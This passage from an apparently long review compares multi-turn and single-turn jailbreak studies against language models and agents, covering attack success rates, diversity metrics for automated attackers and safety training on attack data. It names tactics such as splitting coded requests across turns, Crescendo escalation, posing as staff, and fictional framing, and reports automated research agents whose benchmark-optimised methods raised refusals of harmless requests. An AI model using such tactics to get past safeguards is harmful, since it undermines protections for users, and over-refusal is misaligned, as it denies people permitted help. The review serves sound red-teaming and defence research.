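If $S_5$ is 45% and $R_5$ is 55%, extra attempts account for 25 of the 40 points, feedback for 10 and history for 5. The history term can be negative if the conversation history makes the target more cautious.

An attacker who opens a new chat for every message still gets extra attempts and feedback, so a developer can test the effects of both with single-turn methods. Only the history term measures failures that single prompts miss. None of the main studies reports all four rates. Zhang and colleagues warn in MT-JailBench that one attack may beat another because of "simply a larger search budget".

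### The same content in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, sent each attack to the target model once as a single prompt and once as the same text split across several messages. Each attack disguised a harmful request with a simple word code and included the key. The attacker never read the replies, and the split version made its request only in the last message, so the split version could not benefit from feedback or extra attempts.

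The team hand-labelled 382 results from eight 2024 models. On average, 21.0% of the single prompts and 24.1% of the conversations succeeded.

Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on the finding that different attacks worked in each format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt and none worked only as a conversation.

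However, the team ran each prompt only once in each format, and replies vary by chance. If every prompt worked 22% of the time in either format, about 5% of prompts would work in both and 34% in just one, so 88% of the successful attacks would seem to depend on the format. Real prompts differ in reliability, which lowers that figure, but a 50% mismatch is still weak evidence on its own. On Opus, most of the mismatched attacks worked in the same format, which is better evidence, but the percentages could come from as few as twelve attacks, with five working only in that format and one only in the other.

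Weaker models often failed to decode the request. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single prompts and 16.7% of the conversations. Among attacks that the target understood, the average success rates were 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for conversations. Among requests that a model understood in both formats, most of those that worked in only one format worked as conversations. Splitting a request across turns may therefore help more against capable models.

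Splitting an attack across several messages did not always help it get past filters. Gibbs and colleagues built a filter from GPT-4 that blocked all the attack conversations but missed 14.1% of the single prompts. An attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any message, so each extra message gave the filter another chance to catch the attack. NeMo Guardrails, an existing filtering toolkit, also blocked every attack conversation when it ran on GPT-4, but it flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations.

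The experiment leaves out the gradual escalation that supporters of conversational attacks consider most important. In the published example, the target's first replies are requests for the missing text, so it never builds on sensitive material it wrote earlier. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that attacks such as Crescendo don't fit into a single prompt, which makes them hard to test this way.

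In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. They used fixed templates to combine the attacker's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, without the target's replies. The method, called M2S, has three layouts. Two are lists and one resembles a short program.

| Target | Original conversation | Each packed layout | Best of the three layouts |
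|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

Three layouts and four targets give twelve comparisons between a packed prompt and its conversation. The packed prompts did better in six and worse in six, and their average lead was under two points. The abstract reports gains of up to 17.5 points, but that figure comes from comparing the best of three packed prompts with one try at the conversation.

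The choice of data favoured the conversations, since all of them had already worked once. However, the judge read only the last reply of a conversation but the whole answer to a packed prompt, which could cover every question, so the scoring favoured the packed prompts. Packing also made replies with the judge's top score for harm less common in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, they fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%.

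Some tactics depended on the conversation. Asking the target to continue from its own refusal became less effective after packing, presumably because a packed prompt contains no refusal. However, irrelevant instructions meant to distract the target became more effective.

For most of these attacks, the target's replies seem to have added little once the attacker's messages existed. But people wrote those messages while reading replies, so the conversation may still have been necessary for finding them. Packing also keeps the attacker's earlier messages, so it can't show whether those are needed. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* examines that question.

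Either way, a developer can use M2S to store a successful conversation as a single prompt and replay it with fewer tokens. The packed prompts averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 2,732 for the conversations.

### A test that needs no judge of harmful text

Gibbs and colleagues relied on human labels, and Ha and colleagues relied on a judge model. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, avoid the problem by attacking an agent that can act. Their target, the Operator, uses software tools to manage a simulated office, bank account, travel service or Slack workspace. The attacker has no tools and can only talk to the Operator, as a stranger might write to someone's automated assistant.

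Each goal is an action that the Operator would normally refuse, such as handing over the user's passport number. After every message, a program checks whether the Operator has leaked the data or made the tool calls the goal requires, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

The researchers still had to distinguish refusals from incompetence. They ran each task 100 times with an untrained attacker and kept 41 tasks for the final test. The untrained attacker had succeeded one to six times on each of these, and over 80% of its failures involved an explicit refusal. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Slingshot, an attacker with 7 billion parameters, on 70 easier tasks. A judge model helped score attempts during training but did not determine what counted as success. Against an Operator with 32 billion parameters, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time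 on the test tasks, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker.

To find out what extra turns added, Nellessen and Kachman trained one attacker that could send a single long message and another that could send up to three messages. The single-turn attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1%, and the multi-turn attacker's at 77.4%. Both ended up sending short, command-like messages instead of the elaborate social engineering the researchers had expected. The single-turn attacker used only about 70 tokens, though it could have used many more. The researchers conclude that one well-chosen message could exploit gaps in the Operator's safety training, so later turns added little.

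The three-turn attacker had extra attempts, feedback and history, so the 4.3-point gap combines the effects of all three. Extra attempts alone could explain it, since allowing ten separate attempts at each task instead of one raised Slingshot's success rate from 67.0% to 80.4% in the main test. The gap is also the difference between the peaks of two training runs, so some of it may be due to chance.

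These results may not apply to better-defended targets. Nellessen and Kachman tested the single-turn attacker, which was trained only against Qwen, on other models. It succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 40.7% for an untrained attacker given plain instructions. It succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and never on Claude 3 Haiku. Nobody tested whether the three-turn attacker would have done better on those two models. Three turns are also too few for an attack like Crescendo, which can take ten.

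### What the target's memory adds

Researchers can measure the effect of conversation history by changing only which earlier messages the target model receives. Russinovich and colleagues did this on a small scale in their swear-word test, where Llama 2 became far less likely to comply once they removed the first message.

*Not All Turns Matter* ran turn-deletion tests on full attacks and found that nearly half of the earlier turns in successful conversations made a difference. The paper adds that a message refused early in a conversation may work after enough preparation. Its evidence is that when a guard model labels each of the attacker's messages as safe, controversial or unsafe, the labels follow different patterns in successful and failed conversations. That comparison doesn't test the same message at different turns, so differences between the goals may explain some of the pattern.

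A message can depend on earlier turns even if the attacker didn't need a conversation to succeed. "Fill in the blank" means nothing without the draft that came before it, but a completely different single prompt might have obtained the same code. To find out whether the conversation was necessary, researchers have to compare whole multi-turn attacks with single-prompt attacks.

Kour and colleagues made a nearly fair comparison by giving revised single prompts and conversations the same number of model calls. The single prompts did slightly better, but the models were old and both methods scored low.

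Belaire and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the target could see. Letting it see the whole conversation made their attacker less successful against Llama 3.1 8B but more successful against GPT-5.4-mini, so the effect of conversation history on one target may not hold for another.

### The largest reported gaps

Studies that give the multi-turn attacker several advantages at once find much larger differences. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports that its attacker jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. The attacker, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request, reads the reply and tries again in the same conversation until it succeeds or runs out of turns. It also keeps a record of what has worked on earlier requests.

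Reddy and colleagues credit the improvement to gradual steering and to the erosion of the target's defences over time, but they didn't test five separate prompts for comparison. By the ASR@*k* formula, five independent attempts that each worked 35% of the time would succeed at least once 88% of the time if all the goals were equally hard. Some goals are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower and the conversation may well have helped, but the experiment can't show by how much.

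*MultiBreak* compares single prompts with conversations of two to six turns. An attacker wrote the messages in these conversations in advance, without feedback from the target being tested. In one comparison, the attack success rate was up to 44.8 points higher with six turns than with one.

That figure exaggerates the benefit of conversation, partly because the researchers collected only conversations that had worked on other models, while a different attack generator wrote the single prompts. The 44.8 points also come from the five categories of harm in which single prompts had done worst. If single prompts did badly in a category partly by chance, a second test there would tend to have better results, whatever the format.

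A further test used 50 goals that were not in the collection, and the gains were much smaller.

| Target | One turn | Two to six turns | Seven to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Even this comparison gave the conversations an advantage, because a generator trained on successful attacks wrote them, while the single prompts were the original requests from another dataset. With 50 goals, a rate of 8% is only four successes, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. The two main judges were also unreliable on some targets. In a human check, Llama Guard flagged 60.0% of the DeepSeek model's harmless replies as harmful, and the GPT judge agreed with people on only 13.4% of that model's replies.

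The most widely reported gaps come from two studies by Cisco, which sells AI security products. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used one of these products to test eight open-weight models. They say their findings should inform readers about "the value of professional AI security solutions". The average success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. The gap ranged from 10.53 points on Google's Gemma 3 1B to 73.48 points on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

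The ranking of the models also changed. Single prompts worked more often on Gemma (15.33%) than on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (6.35%), but conversations worked less often on Gemma (25.86%) than on gpt-oss-20b (39.66%). Chang and colleagues suggest that the small gap between Gemma's two rates reflects Google's attention to safety. Gemma was also by far the smallest of these models, with one billion parameters, so it may have been worse at following a long conversation.

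Chang and colleagues write in their abstract that multi-turn attacks succeed two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks, but their published figures give ratios of 1.7 to 8.5. Each single prompt got one reply, while the conversational attacker could adapt and try again. They note that repeating a single prompt might have raised its success rate.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran similar tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn tests used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, fewer than 500 attacks per model. The table shows nine of the models. Its last column gives the highest success rate that five independent tries could reach, given each model's single-prompt rate.

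| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Gap in points | Five tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 63.2% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning** | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 87.6% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 13.0% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning** | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 74.6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 21.6% |
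| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 10.5% |
| **Nova 2 Lite** | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 87.5% |
| **Nova Micro** | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 99.5% |
| **Nova Lite** | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 99.4% |

Five tries could in theory produce nearly all of the multi-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning. Real retries would succeed less often because goals differ in difficulty. The multi-turn rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are at least ten points above what five tries could produce, so something besides retries must have contributed.

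Attacks on Amazon's Nova models had success rates 26 to 35 points lower in conversations than with single prompts, which suggests that the test material also affects the gap between the two. Extra attempts can't lower a success rate, and an attacker in a conversation could always open with the best single prompt. Remembering earlier turns may have made these models more cautious, but Conley and Chang also used different prompts and categories in the two tests. That difference could inflate the gaps for other models just as easily as it lowers them for Nova.

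The results by attack type also give reason to doubt that conversation history explains most of the gap. Crescendo depends heavily on the target's earlier replies, yet it had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies, at 20.04%. Role play, which also works in a single prompt, had the highest, at 29.89%.

Even so, the two tests would lead a developer to choose different models. Single prompts worked on Nova 2 Lite about twelve times as often as on GPT-5.4, while multi-turn attacks worked on GPT-5.4 about three times as often as on Nova 2 Lite. The comparison between the two versions of Grok is more reliable because both faced the same tests. Turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points and that of single prompts by about 10. A developer who measured only single prompts would have greatly underestimated the effect of reasoning.

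Conley and Chang recommend that companies publish both rates and review any model with a gap of more than 15 points between them. Eight of the 15 models have a gap that large. They say their results describe models without the filters of a finished product.

### How each side can read the results

The studies with the smallest differences are also the ones that hold the most constant.

| Study | What the multi-turn version had that the single-turn version lacked | Difference in success |
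|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and colleagues | History, without escalation | +3.1 points |
| Ha and colleagues | The target's own replies | −14.3 to +7.8 points |
| Belaire and colleagues | History | −12.7 and +6.0 points |
| Nellessen and Kachman | Attempts, feedback and history | +4.3 points |
| *MultiBreak*, new goals | Extra messages, history and a trained attacker | +2.8 to +12.8 points |
| Reddy and colleagues | Attempts, feedback and history | +51 points |
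| Conley and Chang | Attempts, feedback, history and different prompts | −34.7 to +55.3 points |

When researchers keep the content or the budget equal, the average difference between conversations and single prompts is small and sometimes favours single prompts. Sceptics can therefore argue that conversation is mostly a convenient way to retry. A developer with a fixed budget might then do better with a strong single-turn search, which is easier to repeat and can run in parallel.

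Supporters of multi-turn attacks can reply that the controlled studies leave out the attacks that matter most to them. Gibbs and colleagues split a finished request into pieces, and Ha and colleagues started with messages that a conversation had already produced. Neither study shows that a single-turn attacker could have found an equally good prompt on its own. Average results can also hide goals that an attacker can reach only through conversation.

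Supporters also have evidence that defences built for single prompts can fail in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports a 54.2% success rate for Crescendo against circuit breakers, on ten goals that the model refused when asked directly. Earlier work found that single-turn attacks on the same defence succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The 54.2% figure is uncertain, and the two figures come from different attacks and scoring methods, but those problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

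Realism is another argument for testing conversations. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang says that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use", because real adversaries continue after a refusal. That is a good reason to test persistent attackers, but they can also start a new chat, and a study that allows only one prompt doesn't represent that either.

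On present evidence, extra attempts and feedback probably account for much of the largest gaps between multi-turn and single-turn results. Conversation history clearly matters for some attacks, but its average effect on current frontier models is unknown.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would give every attacker the same goals and the same number of messages to the target, counting retries and deleted turns. With a budget of five messages, for example, it would compare prompts written without seeing any replies ($S_5$), prompts revised after each reply but sent in new chats ($R_5$), and a normal conversation ($C_5$). The first prompt in the $S_5$ condition would also give $S_1$.

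Researchers would need to train or instruct an attacker separately for each condition. An attacker trained only on conversations would probably write poor single prompts, which would make conversation history look more useful than it is. In every condition, a goal should count as met if any reply meets it. Tasks like Nellessen and Kachman's would remove disputes over judging. For harmful text, the judge should score each reply without knowing which condition produced it, and people should check a sample from each condition.

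A second stage would show which part of the history mattered. The researchers would take the final message of each successful conversation and send it to the target perhaps twenty times in each of four ways:

- with the full history
- with no history
- with the attacker's earlier messages but none of the target's replies
- after an unrelated, harmless conversation of the same length

The unrelated conversation would show whether length alone weakens the target's safeguards. Repeating each version would avoid the problem in Gibbs and colleagues' study, where a single chance reply could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

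The experiment should include several targets, because Belaire and colleagues found that memory had opposite effects on two models. It would also need more goals than most benchmarks contain. With success rates near 50%, measuring the difference between two conditions to within three percentage points would take about 2,100 goals per condition, or fewer if every condition used the same goals. At five messages per goal, the three conditions would require at most 31,500 messages to each target. That is slightly more than the 30,090 single prompts that Conley and Chang sent across all 15 of their models.

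## Whether finding many kinds of failure matters more than reaching a set goal

Suppose two attackers each try 100 harmful goals once. The first achieves 90 of them, always by posing as a staff member testing the system. The second achieves only 30, but uses a different strategy each time. The first attacker is three times as good by attack success rate.

The developer then retrains the model to reject the false claim. The first attacker's success rate falls from 90% to zero, which leaves the developer with no known weaknesses to fix, although the model may have dozens of others. If the second attacker used the same trick once, its rate falls only to 29%, and the developer still has 29 known weaknesses to fix.

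But the first attacker found a trick that works on almost any request and that anyone could copy. That attacker is also more likely to have reached the worst goal on the list. If all the goals were equally hard, it would have had a 90% chance of reaching any particular one, compared with 30% for the second attacker. A developer deciding whether to release the model tomorrow should worry more about the first attacker's result, but the second's is more useful for planning the next round of safety training.

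In *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods tend to favour success over diversity and may score well by repeating a few strategies. Their goal-driven attacker, GALA, starts with six tactics and adds new ones derived from successful conversations. Supporters of fixed goals can answer that finding one way to get instructions for a weapon matters more than finding thirty ways to get a rude reply.

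### How to measure variety

Self-BLEU compares the wording of *N* prompts:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(q_i,\ \{q_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Self-BLEU measures how much of one prompt's wording also appears in the others, so a lower value means more variety. *PersonaTeaming* reports one minus Self-BLEU, counting only single words. An attacker could raise that score by swapping in synonyms while repeating the same trick.

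Embedding distance compares meaning instead. If $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt *i*, the average distance between pairs is

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big]$$

This measure is less sensitive to synonyms but very sensitive to a prompt's subject. In one comparison in *CoFiBreak*, prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.347. An attacker that pasted 500 goals into one template would therefore look varied.

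An attacker's variety score can depend heavily on differences between the goals it is given. With attacks on all the AdvBench goals pooled, ADV-LLM, a trained single-turn attacker, scored 0.305 for variety, not far below the CoFiBreak attacker's 0.372. When the researchers removed the information that identifies the goal from the embeddings, ADV-LLM's score fell to 0.004, while CoFiBreak's was 0.363.

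How varied a method's attacks appear also depends on whether researchers compare attacks on the same goal or on different goals. Rahman and colleagues reported that X-Teaming's attacks were more varied than ActorAttack's (0.466 to 0.288). With goal information removed, *CoFiBreak* also found X-Teaming more varied among attacks on the same goal (0.212 to 0.134). But when it pooled attacks across goals, the two scored almost the same (0.209 and 0.210). X-Teaming writes several different plans for each goal, but the sets of plans may be similar from one goal to the next.

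Longer prompts also tend to have more similar embeddings. In Tava's experiment, two of the three attackers roughly doubled the length of their prompts during training. Comparing only prompts of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%. Most of the loss was therefore probably real, although the adjustment was incomplete because the longest group had no upper limit on length.

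For an archive, researchers can report the share of cells that hold a successful prompt. With *C* cells, $h_c$ as the best harm score in cell *c*, and τ as the threshold for success, this is

$$F = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}[h_c \ge \tau]$$

Attacks succeeded in four of the nine cells in the shop's grid, or 44%. Dropping the row for abusive replies, which had no successes, would raise the share to 67% without any new attacks. An attacker can also fill many cells with one trick, as Rainbow Teaming did when run without its similarity check.

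Counting strategies comes closer to what a developer wants to know. Researchers group successful attacks into clusters, or label them from a list, and count the groups. A plain count gives a strategy that worked once the same weight as one that worked seventy times. The effective number of strategies corrects for this:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of successes that used strategy *k*. Thirty strategies used equally often give an effective number of 30. If one strategy accounts for 71 of 100 successes and 29 others for one each, the plain count is still 30, but the effective number is about 5. Both figures depend on how finely the researchers divide the strategies, since splitting one strategy in two adds to the list without changing any attack.

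An attacker with more successes also has more chances to show a new strategy. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and *CoFiBreak* borrows their solution, rarefaction. If an attacker has *N* successes and $N_k$ of them use strategy *k*, the expected number of strategies in a random sample of *n* successes is

$$E[K_n] = \sum_k\left[1-\binom{N-N_k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right]$$

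Comparing attackers at the same *n* removes the advantage of having more successes.

The distance between embeddings also doesn't always reflect variety in strategy. In the last round of one of Tava's training runs, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing, such as presenting the request as fiction. In another run, the share was 32%, and three other families of strategies each made up at least 17%. Yet the two attackers kept almost the same share of their original embedding distance, at 64% and 62%.

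None of these measures considers how much harm a success could do. A severity-weighted score gives each goal *g* a weight $w_g$ and sets $s_g$ to 1 if the attacker meets it:

$$V = \frac{\sum_g w_g s_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

Suppose that five of the 100 goals in the opening example are severe. The first attacker meets 90 minor goals and no severe ones, and the second meets 25 minor goals and all five severe ones. If a severe goal counts twenty times as much as a minor one, the first attacker scores 46% and the second 64%. If it counts five times as much, the first scores 75% and the second 42%. The result depends on the weights, so a developer should set them before seeing which goals each attacker met.

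### What a list of goals leaves out

A goal-driven attacker can find new strategies, but it can't find a harm that isn't on its list. If *H* is the set of harms that matter and *G* is the list of goals, then

$$\text{coverage of harms} \le \frac{|G \cap H|}{|H|}$$

A list that contains 200 of 1,000 kinds of harm limits coverage to 20%, however good the attacker is. Guo and colleagues report that DialTree discovered strategies absent from its training data, but they scored it on 200 HarmBench goals, so even a perfect score would not have covered any other harm.

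Researchers sometimes leave out the most dangerous goals on purpose. Tava excluded the chemical and biological category from a planned HarmBench test, which cut the list from 200 goals to 172. That is a sensible precaution for a public experiment, but readers can learn little about the worst outcomes from a high score on such a list.

Prompt discovery has no such limit in principle. However, the size of *H* is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of it a broad search has covered. With a list of goals, a developer can at least check whether an attacker tried each one.

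### Whether variety costs success

Training an attacker only for success often makes its attacks less varied, but it can still meet its goals. Before training, Tava's three attackers met 15% to 23% of 26 test goals within eight attempts. After training, all three met every goal, although their attacks on each goal had become much more alike.

*CoFiBreak* tried to train a conversational attacker for both success and variety. The attacker earns one reward for using strategies that are rare among its other attacks on the same goal, and another for content that differs from other attacks, measured after removing the goal from the embeddings. It receives these rewards only for attacks that pass an effectiveness threshold.

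The table shows seven of the ten attackers compared. Success is measured by ASR@10 on AdvBench, and variety by embedding distance with the goal removed. TROJail is another trained conversational attacker.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ADV-LLM** | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.004 |
| **SEMA** | 97.1% | 24.4% | 0.174 |
| **X-Teaming** | 90.4% | 18.4% | 0.209 |
| **GOAT** | 55.2% | 2.1% | 0.223 |
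| **Crescendo** | 85.8% | 36.0% | 0.259 |
| **TROJail** | 65.8% | 11.0% | 0.340 |
| **CoFiBreak** | 98.8% | 71.0% | 0.363 |

Among the nine earlier attackers, the more varied ones tended to be less successful against Llama. This pattern did not appear against Claude Opus 4.6, where Crescendo was the most successful of the nine and the second most varied. A trade-off between variety and success measured on one weak model may therefore not hold for a stronger one.

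CoFiBreak had the highest success rate on both models and the most variety, although it had trained only against Llama. Against GPT-5-mini, however, SEMA led on AdvBench by 26.9% to 20.0%, while CoFiBreak led on HarmBench by 35.2% to 23.3%.

The variety scores are somewhat biased towards CoFiBreak, because its training rewarded nearly the same quantity. A better test used a separate list of 397 detailed strategies. Against three frontier models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these strategies as SEMA for the same number of successful attacks. But one conversation can contain several strategies, and the count doesn't show which of them made the attack work.

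That test also showed that models have different weaknesses, which is a practical reason to want variety. Successful attacks on GPT-5-mini most often hid the request in a fictional context, while those on Claude Opus 4.6 most often asked for instructions step by step. An attacker that knew only the first strategy could make Claude look safer than it is. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all strategy uses on each model, so a short list of known tricks would miss a lot.

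Pushing harder for variety eventually reduces success. On 30 HarmBench goals, CoFiBreak's ASR@5 was 100% with a low weight on variety, 93.3% with the standard weight and 73.3% with about twice the standard weight. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised variety from 0.259 to 0.321 but lowered ASR@1 from 66.7% to 41.3%. With five attempts, the difference was only two goals out of 30, so a developer who can retry loses much less.

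Variety can also help attacks succeed. Removing CoFiBreak's reward for rare strategies lowered its ASR@1 by 9.4 points and made its attacks less varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that, in one configuration, a diversity term helped on unfamiliar tasks and reduced success only slightly on familiar ones. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo's chance variation worked about as well over repeated runs as X-Teaming's planned strategies, so variety doesn't always need to be planned.

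### Training on what the attacker finds

Supporters of broad search expect variety to matter most when developers use successful attacks as training data. Training on single prompts stops similar prompts from working, but in Rainbow Teaming a new search against the retrained model still found others that worked.

Tava repeated the cycle of attack and repair twelve times. In each round, the target learned to prefer a short refusal to its harmful answer for up to 64 successful attack prompts. It also trained on up to 32 harmless requests that it should still answer. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two out of 56, or 3.6 percentage points.

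Despite the repairs, the attacker's median success rate against the current, retrained target rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. By then the attacks had narrowed, so the target was learning from a smaller range of examples. Tava did not test a more varied attacker, so the experiment can't show whether variety would have helped the target resist the attacks.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found that repairing the target model delayed the decline in the variety of attacks, but by the 24th iteration the attacks were about equally narrow with or without the repairs.

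### Training on conversations

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations for safety training that average about five turns each. They started with 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and gave the attacker varied personas, contexts and approaches. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the target's harmful replies with refusals.

They fine-tuned two small models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with general training data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the general data alone, or on the general data with SafeMTData, a much smaller set built with ActorAttack. The table gives attack success rates. An asterisk marks results from a stronger attacker setup with up to 50 plans and ten turns.

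| Model and safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, general data only** | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData** | 93.7%* | 8.9% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train** | 52.2%* | 18.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, general data only** | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, SafeMTData** | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, XGuard-Train** | 40.9% | 18.2% |

In their text, Rahman and colleagues give lower X-Teaming rates for Llama (49.1% with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train), presumably from the standard setup. Their reported 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData is the relative drop in the average rate across both attacks, from 29.0% to 20.8%.

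Rahman and colleagues say that SafeMTData probably overfits to ActorAttack. But XGuard-Train was likewise generated with X-Teaming, and each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that produced it. It is fairer to compare how each did against the other attack. On Llama, XGuard-Train substantially reduced ActorAttack's success rate, from 44.0% to 18.9%. On Qwen, it reduced the rate only from 21.4% to 18.2%, and SafeMTData barely affected X-Teaming.

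XGuard-Train is therefore good evidence that training on conversations can protect against conversational attacks, but weaker evidence that variety was the reason. It also has 14,000 conversations, about nine times as many as SafeMTData, so quantity could explain some of the difference.

Training on the multi-turn conversations in XGuard-Train did little to protect models against single-prompt attacks. On a test of adversarial single prompts, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 23.7% for Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% for Qwen. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 70% to 63%.

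### Whether single-turn safety training carries over

Safety training on single prompts may not protect a model in conversations, though developers would save a lot of effort if it did. Adversarial single prompts worked on the general-data Llama model 25.8% of the time, while X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks worked 80.5% of the time. This comparison is only a first hint, because the two tests used different requests and X-Teaming had up to ten plans for each.

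The evidence is mixed on whether defences trained on single-turn data also protect models in multi-turn conversations. Circuit breakers trained this way seemed much weaker against the multi-turn attack Crescendo than against single prompts. Retraining Zephyr on its single-turn failures did make it safer in conversation, but it also refused more harmless requests, which may explain part of the improvement.

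Single-turn training therefore seems to carry over partly to conversations. How much it carries over probably depends on whether the model has learned to recognise a harmful aim or only the form of certain prompts. A developer can find out only by testing the model with conversations.

### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

In August 2026, Anthropic released a larger test of whether such repairs carry over, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would fix ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and the agents then saw the model's score on three to five public benchmarks.

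The score for benchmark *b* is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't score well by fixing only one kind of attack. The jailbreak benchmarks contained harmful requests modified with adversarial suffixes, role-play personas and rewritten wording.

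The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with 67% for jailbreaks. These figures are somewhat high because each is the best of many noisy results, usually 150 or more. But the leading method for each failure also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then audited the repaired models with Petri in conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every length. For two of the failures, exact scores from the three-turn audits show how much of the gain carried over. Petri's judge scored conversations from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

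| Failure | Gap closed on benchmarks | Audit score before | Audit score after | Gap closed in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| **Deception** | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

In the last column, a score of 1 is perfect. The repair for prompt injection carried over to conversation almost completely, but most of the gain on deception did not. Developers therefore can't use a high benchmark score to predict how a repaired model will behave in conversation. Higher scores also brought diminishing returns, since a mid-ranked method did about as well in the deception audit as the top-ranked one.

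Even when the jailbreak audit ran for five turns, it did not test gradual escalation as Crescendo does, because the auditor was instructed to send one harmful request in a newly invented disguise. The repair may well reduce single-turn jailbreaks in unfamiliar forms, but nobody has shown that it stops attacks that build up over several turns.

A further experiment gives the clearest evidence that finding many kinds of failure matters for fixing a model. Three teams of agents tried to reduce jailbreaks, each using only one benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for the team using HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. But the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the measures their teams had not used.

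Using one benchmark also rewarded models for refusing more. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, these rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, though the minimum for acceptance was 58%.

The same problem appeared when agents tried to fix ten kinds of harm at once in larger models by optimising the Petri scores directly. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had increased refusals of harmless requests. Without the check for these refusals, the agents would have reported a much safer model that was also much less useful.

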